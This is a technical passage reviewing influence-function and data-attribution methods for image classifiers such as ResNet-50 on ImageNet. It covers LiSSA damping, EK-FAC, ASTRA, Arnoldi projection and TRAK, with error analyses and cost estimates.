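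This is easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong. A sweep over λ with a fixed number of steps will give almost identical scores for every value well below $1/(\eta J)$, which might suggest that the damping doesn't matter. The defaults listed by Wang, Deng and colleagues, a scaling of 5 and 1,000 steps, give an implicit damping of $5/1000=0.005$, five times the nominal $10^{-3}$. Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps to be accurate, but on ResNet-50 even 5,000 steps leave an implicit damping of about 0.1.

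The starting point also matters. Many public implementations start from the query's gradient $g$. If the update adds $g$ unscaled, this only adds one more term to the series. But if the update adds $\eta g$, almost all of the starting $g$ remains in the flat directions of the result. With $\eta=0.002$, $J=200$ and a very small λ, the weight in those directions is 1.4 instead of 0.4. Starting from zero or from $\eta g$ avoids this.

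Stopping the solver early can change the order of the training images, because the remaining error is concentrated in the flat directions. *IF-CPS* suggests that rankings are more robust than absolute scores to uniform approximation errors, but this error is not uniform. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the flat directions matter on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with a small λ of $10^{-4}$. As the solver ran, they split its current answer by curvature, using an EK-FAC approximation of the eigenvectors, and computed the LDS with only the directions whose eigenvalues exceeded a threshold. The steep directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged, and discarding the flat directions lowered it considerably.

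That is evidence against stopping early on small fully connected networks. It is still unknown whether a good LDS on an ImageNet network also depends on the flat directions. The answer determines whether the low-compute settings with $\lambda=5$ are good enough.

### The check against fine-tuning

Klochkov and Liu tested their settings on ImageNet by comparing LiSSA with the PBRF, the reference obtained by fine-tuning from the trained parameters. They picked 25 training images and 500 test images at random. For each training image, they used LiSSA to solve for the iHVP of its gradient and computed its influence on all 500 test images, then measured the same influences by fine-tuning. They did this for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

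In the scatter plots, the two sets of influences lie close to the line of equality for some training images. For others, both are too close to zero to compare. For the rest, both are large and they disagree. Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning moved the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. They don't give the number of images in each group or any overall correlation, so it's unclear how often LiSSA succeeded.

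The fine-tuning reduced the training image's weight by only $10^{-8}$, whereas removing the image would reduce it by $1/n$, which is 78 times as much. If they are right that the disagreements arise because the smaller change is already too large for the approximation, then for these images the influence function cannot be used to predict the effect of removal.

The agreement in the other cases shows that the linear approximation works for some images, but it can't show that LiSSA had taken enough steps. Klochkov and Liu gave the fine-tuning the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA. As long as the network behaves linearly, fine-tuning on the PBRF objective is the LiSSA update applied to the change in the parameters, so both would stop equally far from the solution, with the same implicit damping. Running the fine-tuning several times longer would have tested whether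 LiSSA needed more steps.

LiSSA overflowed for one training image on ResNet-50, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to the length of that image's gradient. With exact Hessian-vector products, this can't be the whole reason. The update is linear in $g$, so a gradient ten times as long gives an answer ten times as long, and a convergent run stays bounded. With finite differences and a fixed δ, a long gradient could make the shift $\delta v$ too large and the products inaccurate. Too small a batch could also cause the overflow. If the ResNet-50 runs really used the batch size of 5 listed in the table, some divergence would not be surprising, and it might also explain some of the disagreements.

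### Signs of a bad run

The clearest sign is that the length of $s$ keeps growing. By the time it has grown a lot, $s$ points mostly along the directions responsible, so their curvature identifies the cause. Compute

$$\kappa=\frac{s^{\top}(G+\lambda I)s}{s^{\top}s}$$

on a large batch, with whatever matrix the solver uses in place of $G$. If κ is above $2/\eta$, the step size is too large, perhaps because of the two meanings of "scale". If κ is negative, the program is using the ordinary Hessian and λ is too small to make its eigenvalues positive. If κ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$, the average update is stable in that direction, and the likely cause is a batch that is too small. The same goes for a run that stays calm for a long time and then suddenly jumps. Repeating it with batches four times as large should get rid of the jumps.

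A run that has stopped too early is harder to recognize. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a common stopping rule, which ends the run when the change between steps falls below a threshold, or after 10,000 steps. But in a flat direction the change per step is always small, even when nearly all of the error remains. The residual $g-(G+\lambda I)s$, computed on a large batch, is a better check. If the solver starts from zero and the matrix-vector products are exact, the residual's component along each eigenvector of $G$, divided by the same component of $g$, is the fraction of the error left in that direction. Steep directions may dominate the norm of the residual, so it also helps to double the number of steps for a few queries and see whether the top training images change.

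If $s$ is nearly parallel to $g$, either λ or the implicit damping is too large. Doubling the number of steps distinguishes the two cases, because it halves the implicit damping without changing λ.

The noise from the batches can be measured by solving the same query twice with different random seeds and correlating the two sets of scores over the training images. If the correlation is low, larger batches or averaging the scores over several runs can reduce the noise. If a larger batch doesn't help, λ may be too small.

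Finally, comparing two solves can reveal programming errors. The influence formula is symmetric, so solving for the query and solving for the training image must give the same score. This holds even if the solves stop early, provided both start from zero and take the same number of steps. If the two scores differ by more than the noise between seeds, the product with $G$ is probably wrong. Likely causes are a poorly chosen δ and batch normalization left in training mode, which makes each image's logits depend on the rest of its batch.

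## Kronecker-factored curvature and preconditioned solvers

LiSSA starts over for every query, and with small damping it needs a very large number of steps. The alternative is to approximate $G$ by a matrix simple enough to invert directly. This matrix needs fitting only once per network, and each query then takes only a few matrix multiplications. The usual choice is K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) or its refinement EK-FAC. Martens and Grosse published K-FAC in 2015 as a method for training networks.

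### K-FAC for one layer

For one image, a fully connected layer computes the outputs $Wa$, where $W$ is the weight matrix and $a$ is the vector of inputs with a 1 appended for the bias. Let $d$ be the vector of derivatives of the log-probability of a label with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $d_ia_j$, so the gradient for the whole layer is the matrix $da^{\top}$.

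If the label comes from the network's own predictions, as in the Fisher information, then the entry of $G$ for two weights in the same layer is the mean product of their gradients. K-FAC splits this mean in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_ia_j\,d_ka_l]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]\;\mathbb{E}[d_id_k].$$

K-FAC's Kronecker factorization would be exact if the inputs were independent of the output derivatives. K-FAC also sets every entry of the curvature matrix $G$ for weights in two different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer.

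With $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $D=\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]$, the approximate block is the Kronecker product $A\otimes D$, the large matrix made by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times $D$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes D^{-1}$. To apply this inverse without building the large matrix, one arranges the layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as $W$ and computes $D^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

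The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which makes 2,049,000 parameters with the biases. The savings are enormous:

| Matrix | Rows and columns | Size at 4 bytes per number | Operations to invert (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact block of $G$ | 2,049,000 | 16.8 terabytes | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| $A$ | 2,049 | 17 megabytes | 8.6 × 10⁹ |
| $D$ | 1,000 | 4 megabytes | 1.0 × 10⁹ |

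When the independence assumption fails, K-FAC can underestimate or overestimate the curvature. Take a layer with one input, one output and two training images. If $a$ and $d$ are both 2 for the first image and both 0 for the second, the true curvature is the mean of $a^2d^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the mean of $a^2$ by the mean of $d^2$ and gets $2\times2=4$. If instead the first image has $a=2$ and $d=0$ and the second has $a=0$ and $d=2$, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

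### Correcting the eigenvalues

Damping complicates the inversion slightly, because $A\otimes D+\lambda I$ is no longer a Kronecker product. The eigenvectors of the two small matrices get around this. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_D$ be those eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$. Each eigenvalue of $A\otimes D$ is then a product $\alpha_j\beta_i$, and the damped inverse takes three steps:

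1. Rotate the gradient: compute $Q_D^{\top}VQ_A$.
2. Divide the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\alpha_j\beta_i+\lambda$.
3. Rotate back: multiply by $Q_D$ on the left and $Q_A^{\top}$ on the right.

EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes only the second step. It replaces each product $\alpha_j\beta_i$ with the mean square of the actual gradients along that direction:

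$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_D^{\top}\,da^{\top}Q_A\big)_{ij}^2\Big].$$

In the two small examples, this gives the correct curvatures of 8 and 0. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the rescaled eigenvalues as the optimal diagonal approximation in K-FAC's eigenbasis, so no other eigenvalues would fit better with the same eigenvectors. But rescaling doesn't change the eigenvectors, which still come from K-FAC and will be wrong if the block's true eigenvectors don't have this product form.

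Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC and conclude that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the same eigenvectors as $G$. Each eigenvalue of $G$ is the mean square of the gradients along its eigenvector, so under this assumption the only error in EK-FAC would be sampling noise. The bound therefore leaves out the errors that matter in practice.

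The eigenvectors and eigenvalues for all the convolutional and fully connected layers of ResNet-50 come to about 180 million numbers, or 0.72 gigabytes. That is seven times the size of the network but easily fits on a GPU. Estimating them takes one pass over the training images for $A$ and $D$ and another for Λ, though a random sample of images may be enough.

EK-FAC uses the damping term λ only when dividing by the eigenvalues plus λ, so the small values that make plain LiSSA infeasible on ImageNet take no more computation than large ones. A user can test a dozen values on the same query in seconds. However, more computation reduces LiSSA's error but not EK-FAC's.

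### Extra assumptions for convolutions

ResNet-50 has 53 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so most of its curvature needs a different derivation from the fully connected case. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of the image, so its gradient is a sum over positions, $\sum_t d_ta_t^{\top}$, where $a_t$ contains the patch of inputs around position $t$ and $d_t$ contains the derivatives with respect to the outputs there. On a 7 × 7 grid, multiplying two such sums produces $49\times49=2{,}401$ terms.

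K-FAC for convolutions makes two more assumptions to remove most of these terms. The first is that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated, which leaves the 49 terms that pair a position with itself. The second is spatial homogeneity, which means that the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, so a single $A$ and a single $D$ can describe all positions.

Neither assumption is very plausible for photographs, because neighboring patches overlap and the subject tends to be in the middle. In the extreme case where all 49 positions contribute the same gradient, the true curvature is 2,401 times that of one position, but K-FAC gives 49 times, which is too small by a factor of 49. EK-FAC can correct some of this error by measuring $\Lambda$ with the full gradient of each image, summed over positions, but it can't correct eigenvectors that are wrong because K-FAC ignored the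 correlations between positions.

One can also sum the inputs and the derivatives over all positions first and then treat the layer as fully connected. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried both versions on diffusion models, and summing first did noticeably worse. EK-FAC skips batch normalization layers, but these contain only 0.2% of ResNet-50's parameters.

### How much each approximation costs

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of each approximation separately, on the small digit classifiers described earlier. They went from the exact Hessian to $G$, then to $G$ with only its layer blocks, then to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. To measure the error of an approximation $\hat H$, they applied its inverse to training gradients $v$, multiplied the result by the exact Hessian, and averaged

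$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v-v\|^2}{\|v\|^2},$$

which is zero for a perfect inverse. They also computed the LDS at each stage. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, these are the shares of the total increase in error and the total drop in LDS:

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
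| Hessian to $G$ | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0.04% | 5% |
| $G$ to layer blocks | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

(The −2% means that the LDS rose slightly at that step.)

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their results support the claim about error better than the claim about attribution quality. Across the eight combinations of training length, depth and width they tested, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC added the most error in six, but it caused the largest drop in LDS in only two and never accounted for more than 46% of the total drop.

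A large error in the inverse therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large loss in LDS. Going from $G$ to layer blocks added only 8% of the error after 1,000 epochs, yet it caused almost half of the drop in LDS. (The drop itself was smaller by then, because all the methods gave more similar results as training converged.)

Still, better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave a higher LDS overall. The eigenvalue correction is worth using because it raised the LDS in every setting and takes only one more pass over the data. Ignoring curvature between layers is more worrying for ImageNet, because Hong and colleagues found that the share of curvature between layers rose strongly with depth, and ResNet-50 has 54 layers with weights. But they also cite theoretical work in which this share vanishes as the number of classes grows, and ImageNet has 1,000. That theory covers only linear models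 and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialization.

It is hard to say how far these results carry over to ImageNet-scale models. The eight-layer network had only about 3,000 parameters, and none of the networks had convolutions, so the two spatial assumptions did not affect the results.

### ASTRA: using EK-FAC to speed up the solver

Plain LiSSA is slow because one step size has to suit both steep and flat directions. EK-FAC gives a rough estimate of the curvature in every direction, which makes it possible to adjust the step size for each. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting solver ASTRA (EKFAC-Accelerated Neumann Series Iterations for TRaining Data Attribution). With $P$ for the EK-FAC approximation of $G$, the update is

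$$s_t=s_{t-1}-\eta\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)s_{t-1}-g\big].$$

Without the factor $(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}$, this is LiSSA. $\tilde\lambda$ is a separate damping for $P$, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues set equal to λ.

Starting from $s_0=0$, the bracket is just $-g$. With $\eta=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step then gives

$$s_1=(P+\lambda I)^{-1}g,$$

which is exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps use the real curvature of a batch to correct it. If the solver uses the exact $G$, it stops moving only when $(G+\lambda I)s=g$, so errors in $P$ make it slower but don't change the solution. In practice, ASTRA starts directly from the EK-FAC answer.

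Preconditioning with EK-FAC speeds up the solver in the earlier example, where $G+\lambda I$ has the eigenvalues 100 and 1. If EK-FAC has the right directions but estimates the eigenvalues as 50 and 2, the ratios of true to estimated curvature are 2 and 0.5. Each step multiplies the error in a direction by one minus $\eta$ times its ratio. With $\eta=0.5$, the error in the steep direction disappears in one step, and the error in the flat direction shrinks by a quarter per step, falling below 1% after 17 steps. LiSSA with $\eta=0.01$ takes 459 steps. But if EK-FAC estimated the steep eigenvalue as 10, the ratio would be 10 and the solver would diverge for any $\eta$ above 0.2. Underestimated curvature, which the assumptions about convolutions can easily cause, limits the step size.

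Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two solvers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small concrete-strength regression task. ASTRA did best with a learning rate of 0.01 on all four and usually converged within 200 steps, whereas LiSSA's best learning rate varied a hundredfold between tasks and its LDS rose more slowly. The comparison used one query per task and ten random seeds.

However, the common learning rate of η = 0.01 depends on the damping λ. Another experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST lowered λ from 0.0052 to 0.0001 and used a learning rate of only 0.0001. ASTRA is easier to tune than LiSSA, but changing λ will probably require changing η as well.

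### ASTRA's results on a ResNet

In the main experiments, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, typically around 0.5 for a single model. Ensembling, which averages the scores over several models trained with different seeds, often raised ASTRA's LDS to about 0.6 by reducing the error that comes from the randomness of training. It helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, presumably because EK-FAC's errors are similar on every model, so averaging can't remove them.

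ASTRA's gain over EK-FAC was especially large for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the only convolutional network in the experiments. Ensembled ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6, and EK-FAC reached 0.25. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.25 is also for an ensemble, so part of the gap may come from ensembling. They trained on only 3,072 images, because measuring the LDS took 5,000 retrainings.

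They attribute the improvement to EK-FAC's assumptions about convolutions, and the solver's settings fit this explanation. For CIFAR-10, they list a learning rate of 0.00014, halved every 50 steps, with a momentum of 0.9, which makes the steps about ten times larger. The effective step sizes therefore sum to about 0.13 over 200 steps. Treating each direction separately, the error shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-0.13r}$, where $r$ is the ratio of true to estimated curvature. This would remove less than 13% of the error in directions where EK-FAC had overestimated the curvature, and 93% where its estimate was 20 times too low. So unless the listed rates are wrong, these runs mostly corrected severe underestimates and were far from an exact iHVP. More steps might improve the LDS further.

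In the earlier experiment with λ at 0.0001, LiSSA was slowest in the flat directions, and the LDS was lower without them. ASTRA reduced this lag substantially, but its LDS was also lower without the flat directions. As Wang, Nguyen and colleagues lowered the eigenvalue threshold from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$ in five steps, the LDS rose for both solvers. The split between flat and steep directions is only approximate because the eigenvectors came from EK-FAC.

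### What ASTRA would take on ImageNet

With batches of 256, 200 solver steps process 51,200 images, or 4% of ImageNet. If 200 steps were enough for ResNet-50, the solve would take far less computation than scoring the training images afterward.

The noise from small batches makes this uncertain. Preconditioning enlarges the steps in flat directions, and the noise in those directions grows with them. One can apply Klochkov and Liu's batch size rule to the preconditioned matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is about 1 if EK-FAC is accurate. With $\eta$ near 1, the minimum batch size is then about

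$$C\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda},$$

where the sum roughly counts the directions with more curvature than $\lambda$. With λ at a tenth of ResNet-50's mean eigenvalue, the published trace and largest eigenvalue only narrow the sum down to somewhere between 43 and 23 million. At the low end, ASTRA would be practically free. At the high end, the minimum batch would be larger than ImageNet itself, and the solver would have to use a tiny η and many more steps. The low learning rate in the experiment with little damping suggests that this noise is a real constraint.

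### Image diffusion models

The largest image experiments with EK-FAC and retraining are on diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to training images and generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived K-FAC for this noise-prediction loss and used EK-FAC to trace generated images back to the training data. They trained models with about 38 million parameters on CIFAR-2 (5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes), all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and ArtBench (50,000 artworks).

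EK-FAC influence had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting. When it predicted changes in the training loss, it also beat D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK whose developers had tuned it to the LDS. EK-FAC beat K-FAC in every configuration, consistent with the results on tiny classifiers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed the 2% or 10% of CIFAR-2 or CIFAR-10 training images that were most influential for a generated picture, then retrained. The loss on the picture rose more than when they removed the images picked by TRAK or D-TRAK.

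The scores predicted the actual changes less accurately. They often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated picture, but removal nearly always raised it. Scores based on the training loss also predicted changes in a bound on the picture's log-probability better than scores based on the bound itself. With enough training data, a picture's log-probability hardly depended on which half of the images the model was trained on, so there was little to attribute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the method useful for exploration, but not yet for questions such as copyright, where the size of the effect matters.

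The running times are encouraging for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fitting the curvature took 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, computing the gradients of 200 queries took about a minute, and scoring all training images took almost six hours. Most of this is due to the noise, because each image needed 250 noisy copies. The fit therefore processed 12.5 million inputs, as many as ten passes over ImageNet, whereas a classifier needs only two. (ImageNet pictures are larger, so each pass takes longer.)

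Storing the query results with 8 bits per number saved memory and hardly changed the ranking of the training images. At that precision, 200 queries for ResNet-50 would take about 5 gigabytes.

### Evidence closer to ImageNet

Zhu and Cangelosi report an LDS of 0.46 for a ResNet-50 on Flowers102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower) and 0.43 for a vision transformer on Food101 (101 kinds of dish). They retrained on 100 random halves of each dataset and averaged over 2,000 test images. The ResNet-50 result is encouraging because that architecture is the usual choice for ImageNet, but Flowers102 is much smaller than ImageNet. The results table also doesn't list the solver, so it is unclear whether the scores come from EK-FAC or LiSSA.

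*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares EK-FAC with a new method that needs no curvature matrix, using ImageNet images and Inception-v1, an older convolutional network. The new method moves the parameters randomly around their trained values and records the loss on every image along the way. It then scores a training image's influence on a query by how much their losses rise and fall together. The first-order term of this score is a damped influence function.

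The two methods picked similar and sometimes identical training images. For a picture of a terrier, both found other terriers. Agreement between two different calculations makes a programming error in either less likely. But a much cruder measure of similarity would also find terriers, so these examples are little evidence of how well EK-FAC predicts the results of retraining.

EK-FAC also takes less computation than sampling when searching the whole training set. Sampling 100 sets of weights requires 100 forward passes over all 1.28 million images. Fitting EK-FAC and scoring every image takes about three passes with gradients, equivalent to roughly nine forward passes. Kreer and colleagues recommend their sampling method for small numbers of queries and for finer-grained questions, such as the influence of single words in a text.

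There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that compares EK-FAC or ASTRA with retraining on the full ImageNet dataset. EK-FAC scored low on the ResNet-9, so it may not be accurate on a ResNet-50 either. Anyone who has fitted EK-FAC can still check the solver without retraining, by running ASTRA on a few queries from the EK-FAC answer, with large batches and at least two random seeds, and comparing the rankings of the training images before and after. If ASTRA changes the ranking more than a change of seed does, EK-FAC alone is not accurate enough for that network and damping.

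## Projecting gradients: top eigenvectors and random directions

EK-FAC makes the iHVP fast to compute, but scoring the training images still requires a gradient for each one. At 102 megabytes each, all 1.28 million gradients are impractical to store on disk, so every new group of queries requires another pass over ImageNet. Projection methods need only one pass. They choose $m$ directions in parameter space and store each gradient's components along them, or $m$ numbers per image.

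### The storage arithmetic

Let $P$ be a matrix whose $m$ rows are the chosen directions. The short vector for an image is $\phi(z)=P\,\nabla L(z)$, and the influence score becomes

$$\phi(q)^{\top}\big(PHP^{\top}\big)^{-1}\phi(z).$$

The matrix in the middle has only $m$ rows and columns, so a computer can invert it directly. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 4 bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Numbers per image ($m$) | Vectors for all training images | The matrix $P$ |
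|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 megabytes | 1 gigabyte |
| 200 | 1 gigabyte | 20 gigabytes |
| 15,000 | 77 gigabytes | 1.5 terabytes |
| 25.6 million (no projection) | 131 terabytes | – |

With $m=15{,}000$, a new query takes one gradient, one projection and about 19 billion multiplications, roughly the number in five forward passes through the network.

$P$ itself can take more space than the vectors it produces. If its rows are random, they can be regenerated from a seed instead of being stored, as Klochkov and Liu do. *Under the Influence* describes saving space by giving each weight matrix its own small block of random entries, each 1 or −1. Neither approach works for eigenvectors, so methods that use them keep $m$ small.

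### Arnoldi iteration

Schioppa and colleagues project gradients onto the Hessian eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. They find these eigenvectors with Arnoldi iteration, a standard method that requires only Hessian-vector products.

Suppose one multiplies a random vector $v$ by $H$ again and again. Each multiplication stretches the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so after three steps a component with eigenvalue 100 has gained a factor of a million over one with eigenvalue 1. The vectors $v, Hv, H^2v,\dots$ therefore lean more and more toward the dominant eigenvectors. The space they span is the Krylov subspace, and it contains good approximations of those eigenvectors after far fewer steps than the network has parameters. The algorithm is:

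1. Start with a random vector $w_0$ of length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by $H$, computed on a batch of images. Subtract its components along all the earlier vectors, record their sizes, and rescale the remainder to length one.
3. After $n$ steps, arrange the recorded numbers in an $n\times n$ matrix, which is $H$ restricted to the subspace, and diagonalize it.
4. Keep the $m$ largest eigenvalues and turn their eigenvectors back into directions in parameter space. These are the rows of $P$.

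For example, let $H$ have eigenvalues 100 and 1, and let $w_0$ have equal components along both eigenvectors. The first step gives a vector perpendicular to $w_0$, and the small matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 100 and 1. With two parameters this is exact. With millions, the largest eigenvalues come out accurately and the small ones don't.

In these directions $PHP^{\top}$ is diagonal, so inverting it means dividing by $m$ eigenvalues. Each component of $\phi(z)$ is the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as the parameters move along one row of $P$. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate during the forward pass, without building the gradient. Computing the rates for ten directions takes more arithmetic than computing one ordinary gradient but much less memory per image, which allows larger batches.

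Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 iterations with 512 images each on a single four-core TPUv2, one of Google's older AI chips. This took 15 hours for a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, and the time grew linearly with model size. At that rate, ResNet-50 would take a little over an hour. The 200 iterations use 102,400 images, or 8% of ImageNet, and the resulting eigenvectors are reused for every query.

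### Mislabeled digits

To compare methods, Schioppa and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, after giving 20% of the training images random labels. They ranked the images by self-influence and checked whether the mislabeled ones came first. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts mislabeled images at the top, with a score of 100 for a perfect ranking and about 20 for a random one.

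| Method | Directions | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | – | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi | 10 | 0.2 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi | 100 | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection | 10 | 0.2 | 87.7 |
| Random projection | 100 | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Randomly chosen parameters | 100 | 1.8 | 72.6 |

They describe LiSSA as about 10,000 times slower than Arnoldi, but that figure excludes the 353 seconds Arnoldi took to find its eigenvectors. With that time included, LiSSA took about 14 times as long. The gap would widen on a larger dataset because Arnoldi has to find the eigenvectors only once. Self-influence is also the worst case for LiSSA, since every training image needs its own solve.

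The random projection in this table ignores curvature. It sets $H$ to the identity matrix and approximates the dot product of two gradients, yet it matched or beat Arnoldi. Schioppa and colleagues suspected that their Hessian-vector products were too noisy, but products computed on the full dataset gave almost identical results. They concluded that gradient similarity may suit this network and task better.

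Random projection also beat Arnoldi on the large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with an average precision of 59.0 against 57.0 when both used ten directions and all parameters. With only the top 10% of the parameters, Arnoldi was ahead, 64.4 to 62.3. Arnoldi clearly beat random projection on a much smaller MNIST network trained to convergence with weight decay. The Hessian therefore helped most on the network that came closest to meeting the assumptions behind influence functions.

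### TRAK

Park and colleagues also project at random, but they still use a curvature matrix, which they compute after the projection. Their method, TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which the effect of removing an example is well understood. It has five steps.

**Linearize.** Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss $-\log p$ then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression with only two outcomes, right and wrong. This avoids treating every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as a separate problem. Near the trained parameters, $f$ is roughly linear:

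$$f(z,\theta)\approx f(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The network now behaves like a logistic regression whose input for each image is the gradient $\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)$.

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to get a short vector $\phi(z)=P\,\nabla f(z)$. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues use 15,000 numbers per image. Their GPU code never stores the entries of $P$, which made the projection more than 200 times faster than building the matrix block by block.

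**Score.** Stack the vectors of all training images as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The score of training image $z_i$ for a query $q$ is

$$\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

The last factor is small for images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian and takes up 0.9 gigabytes. TRAK weights all images equally in this matrix, whereas with two classes the Gauss-Newton Hessian would weight each image by $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the empirical Fisher by $(1-p_i)^2$. TRAK's derivation includes the $p_i(1-p_i)$ weight, but Park and colleagues dropped it because the LDS was higher without it.

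**Average.** This step repeats the first three for several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and combines the results. Park and colleagues average the factor $1-p_i$ separately from the rest and multiply the two averages.

Thresholding moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any score that would cross zero to zero. On ImageNet, the amount is chosen so that 1,000 training images keep a nonzero score for each query, because a class has about 1,300 training images.

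An ablation on two-class CIFAR-10 removed one ingredient of the estimator at a time. The full estimator had an LDS of 0.499, which fell to 0.391 without the factor $1-p_i$ and to 0.056 without the inverse matrix, which accounts for curvature. Curvature was therefore essential here for predicting the results of retraining, although it gave no advantage in finding mislabeled digits on the MNIST network with 800,000 parameters.

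### Scores on ImageNet

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, a method that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2022. A datamodel is a direct fit to retraining results. One trains networks on many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_T$, records the output for the query each time, and looks for one weight per training image such that the weights of the included images add up to the output:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_t}\beta_i-f(q,S_t)\Big)^2+\mu\sum_i|\beta_i| .$$

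The second term, whose strength is $\mu$, pushes most weights to zero. It is needed because a datamodel for ImageNet has 1.28 million unknown weights, and nobody can train that many networks. With enough networks, datamodels come close to the best possible LDS, because they are trained to predict almost exactly what the LDS tests.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with times on one Nvidia A100 GPU:

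| Method | Networks trained | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| Influence functions (LiSSA, last layer) | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |
| TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |

TracIn adds up plain gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. TRAK took two days and datamodels took a year. Park and colleagues also ran Schioppa and colleagues' Arnoldi code and found that its scores did not predict the results of retraining very well either.

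The influence-function row is a weak baseline. It covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues point out that TRAK restricted to the last layer is almost the same method. On CIFAR-10 that restriction cut TRAK's LDS from 0.413 to 0.120, so much of the gap on ImageNet probably comes from the missing layers. The running time is extrapolated from 50–100 queries to the whole validation set, and the comparison would be very different for a handful of queries. The table therefore doesn't show how TRAK would compare with EK-FAC or ASTRA applied to all the layers of an ImageNet network.

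A good LDS also doesn't mean that the scores of individual images are accurate. Park and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images with nonzero datamodel weights and compared the datamodel ranking with TRAK's. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.03 for influence functions.

### What averaging over networks buys

TRAK depends heavily on averaging over multiple networks. On two-class CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with 100. On the full CIFAR-10, it was 0.271 with 20 networks and 0.413 with 100.

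Part of the reason is that averaging removes the effects of each network's random seed, as it did for ASTRA. Training on random halves also assigns influence to duplicated images, as Feldman and Zhang's random subsets do.

Influence functions were attractive because they need only the network one already has, but TRAK's best results require training a hundred more. Datamodels took 17.5 minutes per network on ImageNet and TRAK took 29.2, so about 60% of TRAK's time went into training. Those times are for a ResNet-18 with a short training recipe. Training a hundred ResNet-50s for 100 epochs on random halves of the dataset would take 20,000 GPU-hours at Feldman and Zhang's rate. The short vectors also take up 77 gigabytes per network, or 7.7 terabytes for a hundred networks.

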